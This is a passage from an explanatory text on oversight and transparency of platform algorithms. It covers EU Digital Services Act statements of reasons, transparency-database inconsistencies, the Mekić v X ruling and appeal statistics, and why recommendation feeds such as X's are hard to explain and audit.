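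In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe and shifting the blame for errors to operators. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

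Fok and Weld similarly consider it naive to call human supervision meaningful oversight if the AI is better than the person supervising it and explanations mainly persuade that person to agree.

Others accept much of this evidence but think oversight can be improved. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers can be effective if they have enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. On this view, a failed experiment may show only that one of these conditions was missing. Johann Laux (2023) agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and criticises the AI Act for giving little guidance on how to make oversight effective. He proposes building distrust of overseers into the institution, so that others check their work too.

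The experiments support both sides to some extent. Explanations alone rarely produced good oversight, as Green argues. But people caught more errors when checking was easy or when they were paid more for accuracy, so their failures depend partly on the conditions. Human reviewers can also act on facts the AI never had, for example in an appeal. This is one of the main reasons to involve a human, but the experiments didn't measure it, and nearly all of them gave the human and the AI the same information.

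Green's demand for evidence seems the most useful part of his proposal, and platforms could meet it without waiting for a new law. A platform could add posts with known answers to its moderators' queues, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and count how many the moderators correct. The count would also help show whether a moderator who agrees with the classifier in 95 per cent of cases does so because the classifier is good, in which case they will reject many of the planted errors, or because they approve recommendations without reading them and will accept nearly all the errors.

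The test needs enough planted errors to give a reasonably precise result. If moderators correct 40 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30 to 50 per cent, and a platform would need about 400 planted errors to halve that uncertainty. It would also have to repeat the test for each language and type of content, and make sure that no planted error led to a real removal. The test doesn't work for posts on which experienced reviewers disagree, because there is no known right answer. The platform could instead have two moderators decide such posts separately, one with the AI's recommendation and one without, and see how often the recommendation changes the outcome.

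## What is a user told when a platform removes or demotes a post?

In the EU, a platform that removes a post or shows it to fewer people must tell the author and give reasons. Platforms usually cite a rule and include a line about automation, but rarely explain how the system reached its decision.

### One comment, from upload to appeal

Take the comment from the earlier examples, which scored 0.50 for containing a slur and 0.90 once users had also reported it. Suppose its author was quoting the slur to criticise someone who had used it. The platform demotes anything that scores 0.50 or more and queues it for a reviewer, and it removes anything that scores 0.70 or more. (The numbers are invented, and platforms arrange the steps differently.)

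1. *Matching.* At 9:00 the author posts the comment, and software compares it with known material. For an image, it computes a fingerprint, a string of bits that hardly changes if someone resizes the file, and counts how many bits differ from each stored fingerprint. A small enough difference is a match. The comment is new text, so nothing matches.
2. *Scoring.* The classifier finds the slur and returns 0.50. The platform demotes the comment and puts it in the review queue. Some platforms also ask a language model for a second opinion at this point.
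3. *Reports.* By 11:00 several users have reported the comment, and the score rises to 0.90. The platform removes it before any reviewer has read it.
4. *Notice.* The author receives a message about the removal.
5. *Appeal.* The author complains. A reviewer reads the whole comment, sees that the author was condemning the slur, and restores it.

The platform demoted the comment at 9:00 and removed it at 11:00, and EU law requires it to give the author reasons for both restrictions. An author who is told only about the removal won't know that the comment was barely visible for the two hours before it.

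### How many decisions are automated

Platforms must file their reasons in a public EU database, where one field records whether software detected the content and another records whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 per cent of its entries as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99 per cent as detected without automation but decided with partial automation. X marked nearly all as involving no automation, and Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated.

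Some of these differences come from how companies fill in the form. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, a study of the database's first 100 days, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared the entries with the companies' own reports. Meta had reported that between April and September 2023 it automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content from Facebook (94 per cent of the total) and 75.1 million from Instagram (98 per cent). Yet in the database it listed no decisions on either platform as fully automated. Meta may have called them partly automated because its staff check the systems' accuracy in general. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading because no person takes part in the removal itself. A user who is told that a decision was "partly automated" therefore can't tell whether anyone looked at the post.

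The largest platforms must also publish how accurate their automated systems are. Two of the measures are

precision = violations flagged / everything flagged

recall = violations flagged / all violations

For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. These figures can all be true together. If 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the system flags 52 of them along with two harmless posts, it misses almost half the violations but makes only 50 mistakes in a million, so its accuracy rounds to 1.00. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a system that flagged nothing would still score 0.9999.

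Precision is the measure that matters most to people whose posts are removed. A precision of 0.96 means that one flagged post in 25 broke no rule. If that rate applied to all 184 million entries Facebook filed in those six months, more than 7 million would have been mistakes. Comparing platforms is risky because even one platform may not measure consistently. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, a gap large enough to suggest that it measured the two differently.

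### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 14 of the DSA, a platform's terms must explain in advance, in clear and plain language, what restrictions it may impose and what tools it uses to moderate, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The platform must apply these terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights.

Article 17 requires a statement of reasons whenever a platform restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Demotion counts as a restriction. The platform must send the statement by the time the restriction begins, if it has the user's contact details, but it owes none for deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam. The statement must include:

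- the restriction, and where relevant the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a notice of illegal content or the platform's own investigation
- whether the platform used automated means to decide or to detect the content, where applicable
- the law or the term of the contract that it relied on, and why the content breaches it
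- how the user can challenge the decision

*Record Sufficiency*, a 2026 paper on the records organisations should keep of their decisions, calls this the most developed record of its kind with prescribed content.

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Because of the rule on qualified staff mentioned earlier, the law allows a machine to remove the comment, but not to reject the author's complaint by itself. (Micro and small companies are exempt from this duty.)

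Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee, while the platform pays its own share whatever the result. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. Users can also go to court.

Article 24 requires online platforms to send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's Transparency Database. Anyone can search and download them.

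### What a statement of reasons can leave out

Here is an invented statement for the comment, somewhat fuller than many real ones:

> We have permanently removed your comment of 3 December 2026 throughout the EU. The comment breaks section 4 of our Community Rules, which prohibits hateful language about protected groups. We made this decision after other users reported the comment. We used automated means to detect it and to decide. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, contact a certified dispute settlement body, or go to court.

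It covers every heading in Article 17. But in this example the model's workings are known, so one can compare the statement with what happened:

| Question | In the statement | In the platform's records |
|---|---|---|
| Which words or signals counted? | "hateful language" and reports | one slur and the reports, neither of which was enough alone |
| How sure was the system? | nothing | a score of 0.90, with removal at 0.70 |
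| What would have changed the result? | nothing | 0.20 without the slur, 0.50 without the reports |
| Did anything assess the context? | nothing | no |
| Was there an earlier restriction? | nothing | demotion from 9:00 |

The author might guess which word was the problem, but not that the reports were decisive. The author also can't tell from the statement that the system never checked whether the slur was a quotation.

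The DSA requires the information to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, and sufficient for the user to make effective use of the available remedies, but it does not mention scores, thresholds or counterfactuals. A platform could surely quote the offending word and add "we did not assess whether you were quoting someone", and this would give spammers little help in evading the filter. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify because it would help them more. If the restriction is serious enough, the user may be able to get more information under the GDPR.

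### What platforms file in the Transparency Database

In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues examined 131 million statements that the largest platforms, including shops and app stores, filed over ten days in November 2023. The platforms based 99.8 per cent of them on their own terms and 0.2 per cent on the law. Google Shopping filed 52 per cent of the total, so averages over the whole database are of little use for understanding social media.

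Platforms must fill in the field for the facts of the case, which allows up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping entered the same standard paragraph in 99.5 per cent of its statements. In 98.5 per cent of its statements, TikTok used one sentence saying that the decision followed an own-initiative investigation. Facebook and Instagram used only two texts, one for content and one for accounts. Facebook cited "sections 3.2" for every breach of its terms. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that users could use such texts to build a case for redress.

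AliExpress was the exception, giving specific reasons for about 173,000 products, for example that the seller had selected the wrong brand name. A shop's rules are easier to apply than rules on hate speech, but AliExpress shows that large platforms can give specific reasons automatically.

The database's design partly explains the missing detail. It had no field for the user's options for redress, although Article 17 requires that information, and most of the other fields were optional or compulsory only in certain cases. The entries are also separate from the messages users received, which may have been more detailed. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to recover some of the detail by using language models to match the database's categories to platforms' own terms.

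Demotion was especially hard to find. Platforms labelled only 0.08 per cent of visibility restrictions as demotions, nearly all on Facebook. But another 8 per cent were in the category "other", and most of those had descriptions such as "Limited distribution" or "Video not eligible for recommendation in the For You feed". Counting these two descriptions as demotion raises its share to about 7 per cent, almost 90 times the labelled share.

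Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied 353 million database entries from eight social media platforms and found some that contradicted the companies' own reports. TikTok had reported removing 45 per cent of non-advertising content automatically in September 2023, but the figure in the database was 95 per cent for a partly overlapping period. X had reported about 2 million moderation actions in 54 days, most of them automated. It filed 466,000 entries in 100 days, marked them all as not automated, and stated that it had always acted on the day the content was posted. Trujillo and colleagues considered that combination very implausible.

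In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the companies' reports and aligned the database with them. The 2026 study tested the result by checking the reports against the database for how often each platform had acted on its own initiative over breaches of its terms. The two figures should roughly agree.

| Second half of 2025 | Entries in the database | Actions in the company's report |
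|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues could not determine what caused the gaps, though different ways of counting might be one reason. Mislabelled entries cannot explain all of them, because Snapchat, LinkedIn and X filed only 2.45 million, 0.18 million and 0.22 million entries in total, across all kinds of entry, far fewer than the actions they reported. Millions of decisions seem to be missing from the database. The platforms may still have notified the affected users, since notifying a user and filing an entry are separate duties, but outsiders cannot check.

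Some entries also arrived late. The median delay was 31 days for X and almost 18 days for TikTok. X filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year.

On 2 December 2026 the Commission discussed these problems with the largest platforms and national regulators. The topics included data quality, the labels for violations, and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Participants said they were willing to cooperate and publish the most accurate data possible. The law already requires accurate data, so enforcing it might achieve more than another promise. The 2026 study suggests using software to check the companies' reports against the templates before publication, which would be inexpensive.

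### Demotion without notice: Mekić v X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with over 20,000 followers on X, shared a news article about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Two days later other users told him they could no longer find his account, but X had not notified him. He wrote to the company several times and received an automatic reply that referred him to its help pages.

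In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyers explained that the company's automated system for detecting child sexual exploitation had reacted to the post and restricted his whole account. X had then investigated, found no violation and lifted the restriction. While it lasted, his account did not appear in search suggestions, and his posts did not appear in search results or in the timelines of people who did not follow him.

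Mekić represented himself in a small claims procedure. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled that X had broken both its contract with him and Article 17. X argued that it had restricted an account, not "specific information", the term used in the article. The court replied that reducing the visibility of an entire account also reduces the visibility of each post. It found that the automatic reply contained none of the required information, and that the lawyers' letter did not describe the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it. X said that it had sent another message in November about its automated mechanisms, but the court found no proof that Mekić had received it and considered it far too general anyway.

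X also argued that sending such statements would be disproportionate given the number of posts on its platform. The court rejected this argument because X had not substantiated it and because the DSA places extra transparency duties on large platforms. It awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had claimed for the part of his subscription that he could not use. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, adds that X had failed to designate a single point of contact for users. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court in a parallel GDPR case ordered X to disclose the factors behind the automated decision, along with its "reputation scores" and labels for Mekić, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay.

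Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believed this was the first ruling on undisclosed demotion under Article 17. He points out that Mekić's restriction was easier to prove than most, because anyone can check whether an account has vanished from search by searching for it. If a platform only ranks posts lower in other people's feeds, their author sees fewer views, which can also happen because the posts didn't interest people. Such users may be unable to prove that there was any restriction to explain, so they depend on regulators, auditors and researchers with access to the platform's data.

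A Belgian court awarded far more in a similar dispute. Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, received €27,279 for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions by Meta. The events predated the DSA, so the court applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

### Whether reasons change behaviour or seem fair

Volunteers moderate most communities on Reddit. In a study published in 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a moderator or bot had removed their posts. Only 18 per cent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post again.

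The other study covered 32 million posts. Users whose removals were explained had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for platforms because they can't write each one by hand. But moderators chose when to explain, and may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

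Explanations may also affect people who merely see them. In 2024 Jhaver, Himanshu Rathi and Koustuv Saha analysed 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities. Users who had seen moderators explain the removal of other people's posts became more active than similar users who hadn't.

Randomised experiments have had more mixed results. In one, J. Nathan Matias (2019) randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions in a Reddit science community would display the rules at the top. Where the rules were displayed, newcomers were about eight percentage points more likely to follow them, and more newcomers took part. This supports the idea behind Article 14, at least when the rules are short and appear where people write.

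João Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal an example of a removed post with either no explanation, a link to the platform's guidelines, or a specific explanation. The link made people consider the outcome less fair and trust the moderation less. Facebook's database entries cite only a section of its terms, so they are more like that link than a specific explanation.

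The chance to appeal may not make moderation seem fairer either. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against an automated decision in an online experiment. None of them improved participants' sense of control or their views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, compared with having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to the idea of automated moderation or to its inconsistency.

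Perceived fairness is a doubtful goal because a persuasive explanation can make a wrong removal seem fair. For users like Mekić, it matters more whether the reasons help them get the decision reversed, which these studies did not measure.

### How often appeals succeed

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in roughly the first two years of the DSA, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Outside dispute bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest such bodies, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first roughly 1,500 decisions went against the platform. That figure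 includes default decisions, which it made in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content.

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

| | Wrongly removed authors who appeal | Other authors who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
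|---|---|---|---|
| Specific notices | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 60 of 150, or 40% |
| Vague notices | 20 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 20 of 110, or 18% |

The platform makes the same number of mistakes in both rows. With vague notices, fewer people whose posts were wrongly removed realise they have a case, so the platform's record looks better. A regulator who wanted the real error rate would have to draw a random sample of removals, including unchallenged ones, and have independent reviewers judge them.

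### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence, EUbusiness reported. On that view, a user could click a button to disagree with a removal but could not explain, for example, that the removed comment was quoting someone else.

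On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta and made them legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has until the end of March 2027 to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

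The settlement allowed Meta to avoid a possible fine. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough for people whose accounts Meta has wrongly suspended, because Meta apparently also uses automation to handle complaints. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases in Europe this year, wants Meta to disclose who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and to set deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The demand for disclosure is central to Article 20, because a text box is of little use if no person reads what users write.

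The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case is not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and that it may open new proceedings. The commitments improve what users can tell Meta but do not improve the information they receive about the original decision. Other parts of the investigation continue, including one into the visibility of political content. According to Leerssen, that part covers whether Meta informs users when it demotes political posts.

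## Why is a recommendation feed hard to explain?

Removing a post is a single decision, but a feed comes from thousands of small calculations that the platform repeats whenever the user refreshes the app. A post's place in the feed depends partly on posts the user never sees. The general design is known, though. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind For You, the feed its users see by default. After the first release in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that the design was standard and of the kind most major platforms use.

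### The stages of a feed

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code that X released in September 2025. In that version, a refresh works roughly like this:

1. *Gathering candidates.* The system collects about 1,700 posts that it might show. Some come from accounts the user follows, and about 35 different sources supply posts from other accounts.
2. *Predicting reactions.* For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. There are 15 such predictions.
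3. *Scoring.* A formula combines the predictions into one number.
4. *Filtering and re-ordering.* The system removes posts that it considers unsafe, spreads out posts by the same author, and inserts advertisements and suggested accounts. (Some filters run before scoring, such as one that drops every post more than 48 hours old.)

A friend's post can be missing from a feed because no source gathered it, a filter removed it, it scored too low, or the re-ordering pushed it down. The first cause is the hardest to investigate, because a post the system never gathered has no score for an attribution method to explain.

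### Why the numbers in an embedding have no names

A platform cannot run its best model on every recent post for every user, so it needs a fast way to find likely candidates. Most platforms use embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that stand for users and items. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes a pair of networks, one of which turns a user's characteristics and past actions into a list of numbers, while the other does the same for each post. The system then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

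similarity = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Here u is the user's list, v is the post's list, and n is the length of each list. In a small model that X released with the code, n is 256. The posts with the highest similarity become candidates.

During training, software adjusts the numbers so that users end up close to the kinds of posts they engaged with. Only the total matters for this, so no single number has to stand for anything. Suppose the lists had just two entries and, by luck, the first measured cooking and the second politics. Rotating all the lists by 45 degrees mixes the two entries but leaves every similarity the same:

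| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| User | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Cooking post | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Politics post | (0, 4) | (−2.83, 2.83) |
| Similarity of user and cooking post | 6 | 6 |
| Similarity of user and politics post | 4 | 4 |

Both versions recommend the same posts in the same order, but after the rotation neither entry measures cooking or politics. There are infinitely many such rotations, and the similarity formula does not favour one that people can read. Some details of training may favour certain directions, but these may not match anything people can name. Cooking posts still lie in a different direction from politics posts, which is why the sparse autoencoders described earlier can recover some nameable patterns.

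X also looks up embeddings with hash functions, which convert an account's or post's identifier into a position in a table. Since many identifiers can lead to the same position, unrelated accounts may share some of the numbers in their embeddings. The 2025 code contained an older method that sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the release did not include the meaning of each community, although communities sound easier to interpret than embeddings.

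### Readable weights, unreadable predictions

The scoring formula is much easier to understand:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight the company gives to that reaction. X gives positive weights to likes, replies and reposts, and negative ones to blocking, muting and reporting. Here is an example with three reactions and invented weights:

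| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Report (weight −50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.08 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.38 |

Post B ranks above post A, although the user is less likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. If the company cuts the reply weight to 3, post A scores 0.18 and post B scores 0.03, so the order reverses. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 6.75.

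The weights are a policy choice that anyone can read and debate. A reply weight of 10 means that the company values a likely reply ten times as much as a likely "like", and a critic could object that people often reply to posts that annoy them. The predictions can't be read this way, because a model computes them from the user's past behaviour using a very large set of learned numbers. Nobody chose post B's 0.05, yet it affects the order as much as the weight does. If the user's real chance of replying was only 0.02, an accurate model would have given post B a score of 0.08 and put it second.

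People often misread published weights as well. Bekavac and Mayer recall that in 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had 150 times the weight. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not the reactions a post has already received, so these figures don't mean that one reply is worth 27 likes. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a like had a weight of 0.5 in the code that X published in August 2026. If the model gives a particular viewer a 20 per cent chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.10 to the post's score for that viewer, even if the post already has 1,000 likes.

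A post's reach does not rise in proportion to its score either. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned that this could increase the subscribers' reach by a factor of less than two or more than four. In the example, doubling post A's score moves it from second place to first, but doubling post B's score does not change the ranking.

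### Competing posts and constant retraining

X designed its current ranking model so that a post's score does not depend on which other posts the model scores at the same time. This makes the score easier to explain, but users see the post's position in the feed, which still depends on the posts it is ranked against.

Suppose a post C, by the same author as post B, scores 0.30. Before any adjustment, the order would be B, C, A. To keep one author from filling the feed, X lowers the scores of repeated authors. If it halved the score of an author's second post, post C would fall to 0.15 and the order would become B, A, C. Without post B, post C would have kept its 0.30 and come first. A counterfactual explanation for post C's author would have to mention post B, and in other cases it might have to mention posts by strangers.

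The model also changes. X continuously trains its production ranking model on new data, so the version that ordered a feed in the morning may have been replaced by the evening. Staff can adjust the weights too. In 2023 Narayanan noted that Twitter kept its weights out of the main code because it adjusted them too often, and published them separately. The 2025 code has an option, off by default, to vary the weights randomly by user and day. To explain last Tuesday's feed, a platform would need to have saved the model, the settings, the candidates and the user's history as they were when the feed was generated.

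### How a feed shapes its own data

A recommender learns from what users do, but users can only react to what it has shown them. Imagine a user who likes cooking and politics equally and clicks on one in ten posts about each. If the feed happens to show 60 cooking posts and 40 political ones, the user clicks on six cooking posts and four political ones. A system that counted clicks would rank cooking higher and show more of it, even though the user has no preference. Dividing clicks by posts shown would correct this mistake, but the system cannot calculate that rate for a topic it never shows.

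Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learned from behaviour their own recommendations had influenced. The simulated users became more alike in what they consumed without benefiting more from it. Real platforms can reduce this effect, for example by showing some posts at random, so the simulation shows how this feedback loop can work but not how strong it is on any particular service.

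Feedback also affects individual posts. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis of the 2023 release from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, explained that fresh data about reactions to a post came to dominate the model's other inputs. Reactions in the first few minutes therefore strongly affected who saw the post later. Two almost identical posts could fare very differently because different people were online when they appeared.

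An experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, suggests that the loop's effects can persist after the algorithm is switched off. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), nearly 5,000 users took part, and those assigned to the algorithmic feed engaged more with X, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The summary also reports that moving users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed.

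One likely reason is that people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. In a chronological feed, the explanation "You see this post because you follow its author" would then be true, but it would omit the algorithm's role in how the user found that author.

### Patterns that no single feed reveals

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's values with what X showed them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 randomly selected users completed a survey about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and the researchers scored posts on the same values. They also compared each user's For You feed with their Following feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user chose. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted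 with a user's values than posts that matched them, and users were also more likely to engage with the conflicting posts.

No participant could have established this pattern from one feed, since everyone sees some disagreeable posts. Individual explanations would not have helped much. X could truthfully tell each person that it showed a post because it expected a reply, but the pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of people's feeds with their values.

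The scoring formula is a plausible cause, because a large weight on replies favors posts that provoke people. But the study observed the feed only from outside, so it cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effects of the predictions or the choice of candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer argue that research on a feed's output can show that a risk exists, while access to the code can help show where it comes from.

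### Recommenders built like language models

In 2025 and 2026, platforms increasingly turned to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, for their recommendation systems. On an earnings call about the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was working on "merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Engineers do this in several ways, and each affects explanation differently.

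A platform can use a language model to label posts and pass the labels to a conventional ranker. In X's 2025 code, the company's language model Grok could attach 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it was spam, violent or low in quality. Although these labels were in words, the code did not define "low quality" or "slop", so a user who learned that a post had such a label would still not know why Grok had applied it.

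The ranker itself can also be built like a language model. In 2024 Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta described recommenders that treat a person's history as a sequence of actions and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. X adopted a similar design in January 2026. Its ranker uses the type of network behind Grok to estimate the probability of each reaction from a user's past likes, replies and other actions. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most fixed rules from the system.

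Using past actions instead of named features makes the code shorter and cleaner, but it removes places where people could see what affected the ranking. With an older ranker, an analyst could check how much a named feature counted, such as an author's reputation score. With the newer design, the analyst can check which past actions influenced a prediction, but the result may be a long list of small contributions from hundreds of likes.

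In a fully generative recommender, the model produces the identifier of the next item directly. Shashank Rajput and colleagues at Google described one such method in 2023. It first gives every item a short code, such as 12-7-203, derived from an embedding of its content, so that similar items share the beginning of their codes. The model then predicts the code one number at a time. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou reported in June 2025 that its generative system, OneRec, handled about a quarter of the requests in its main app and the app's lighter version. Later that year, Google described PLUM, a related system for YouTube.

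OneRec replaces the separate stages of gathering and ranking with one model. In X's design, an auditor with access can find out which source supplied a post and how it scored on each predicted reaction. A model that generates an item code directly from a user's history need not leave such a record. The codes do not explain the recommendation either. They are derived from embeddings, so a 7 in the second position of a code has no more inherent meaning than a number in an embedding.

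### An audit of X's code

In March 2023, Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, said that publishing the company's code would let anyone determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Narayanan disagreed at the time because Twitter had not released the trained models or the data behind them, so outsiders could not work out why it had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person. He thought releasing them would violate users' privacy.

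Almost nobody audits recommenders by reading their code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 auditing studies, in which only one study, of news apps, had inspected source code. X's 2025 code release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished feed. They used AI models to help locate definitions and trace references, and checked the results themselves.

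They began with X's public statements, which they used only to choose what to inspect. They then started at the code that assembles the feed and checked that the feed could actually reach each component, because a release may contain old code that no longer runs. From there they traced every piece of information back towards its origin, until they either found it in the release or reached something that X had not published. They called the second outcome a dead-end. Finally, they put each component into one of four classes:

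| Class | What an outsider can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | the logic and its settings | the formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | the logic, but not the settings in use | a factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | that the system calls an outside service, and what it gets back | the labels that Grok attaches to posts |
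| IV: opaque | only a name | an internal table of "evergreen" posts |

To show how the classes work, they followed a paying subscriber's reply as it was considered for a viewer who did not follow that subscriber. They could read the 48-hour rule in full (class I). The ranking model that predicted the viewer's reactions was an outside service (class III), and X set the weights for those predictions elsewhere (class II). Two further factors, one for replies and one for accounts the viewer did not follow, each had a default of 0.75. At those defaults, the two factors together would reduce the score to about 56 per cent of its original value (0.75 × 0.75), but X might have been using other numbers.

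Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends: three in class II, six in class III and four in class IV. The dead-ends included the ranking models, the instructions given to Grok, the definitions of its labels, and the switches that determine which components run. The release listed 30 scoring weights, all set to zero by default. Those values would have given every post a base score of zero, so X must have stored the real weights somewhere else. The parts that decided which posts to filter and how to rank the rest fell mostly into the two least inspectable classes.

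X's handling of paying subscribers shows how a model can replace a rule that people could read in the code. By 2025 X had removed the multipliers for subscribers' scores, but it still gave the ranking model the subscription status of a post's author as an input. The model might have learned to raise subscribers' scores, lower them or ignore their status, and nobody could tell which from the code.

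Grok could also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. However, the system could record how many posts of each leaning it had shown to each viewer. This recording was off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had turned it on or what X did with any records.

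They also could not find out how X chose evergreen posts, which it could retrieve through newly added routes. These routes were off by default, so they may never have affected anyone's feed.

X's code release still contained parts of the 2023 system that the feed no longer used, including 36 references to settings that the release did not define. Treating these settings as missing information would have been a serious mistake, but checking which code the feed could reach showed that the references were leftovers. Others have misread X's code in similar ways. In 2023, some accounts announced that they had found the feed's ranking settings when they had found settings for a search tool.

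The four classes measure secrecy better than complexity. A ranking model that X had published in full would meet the definition of class I and still be a black box. Bekavac and Mayer recognise a related limit for language models. X stores the Grok labels it uses for ranking, but an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label. Bekavac and Mayer therefore want access to the stored labels as well as to the instructions and settings.

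Their findings also cover only the released code. They could not determine which parts X was running, how often any rule applied or how much it changed people's feeds. The list of dead ends is more useful for making precise requests to X than for describing what the feed did.

### What X has published since

In January 2026, X replaced the code with a rewritten system that the audit does not cover. Musk had promised monthly releases, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May version came with a small trained model that anyone can run. This model has only two layers and is a snapshot, whereas X's own model is larger and keeps learning.

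In August 2026, X published more of its ranking and filtering system, including the weights for different reactions and the code for many of its filters. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, this made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people outside the company could run the ranker themselves.

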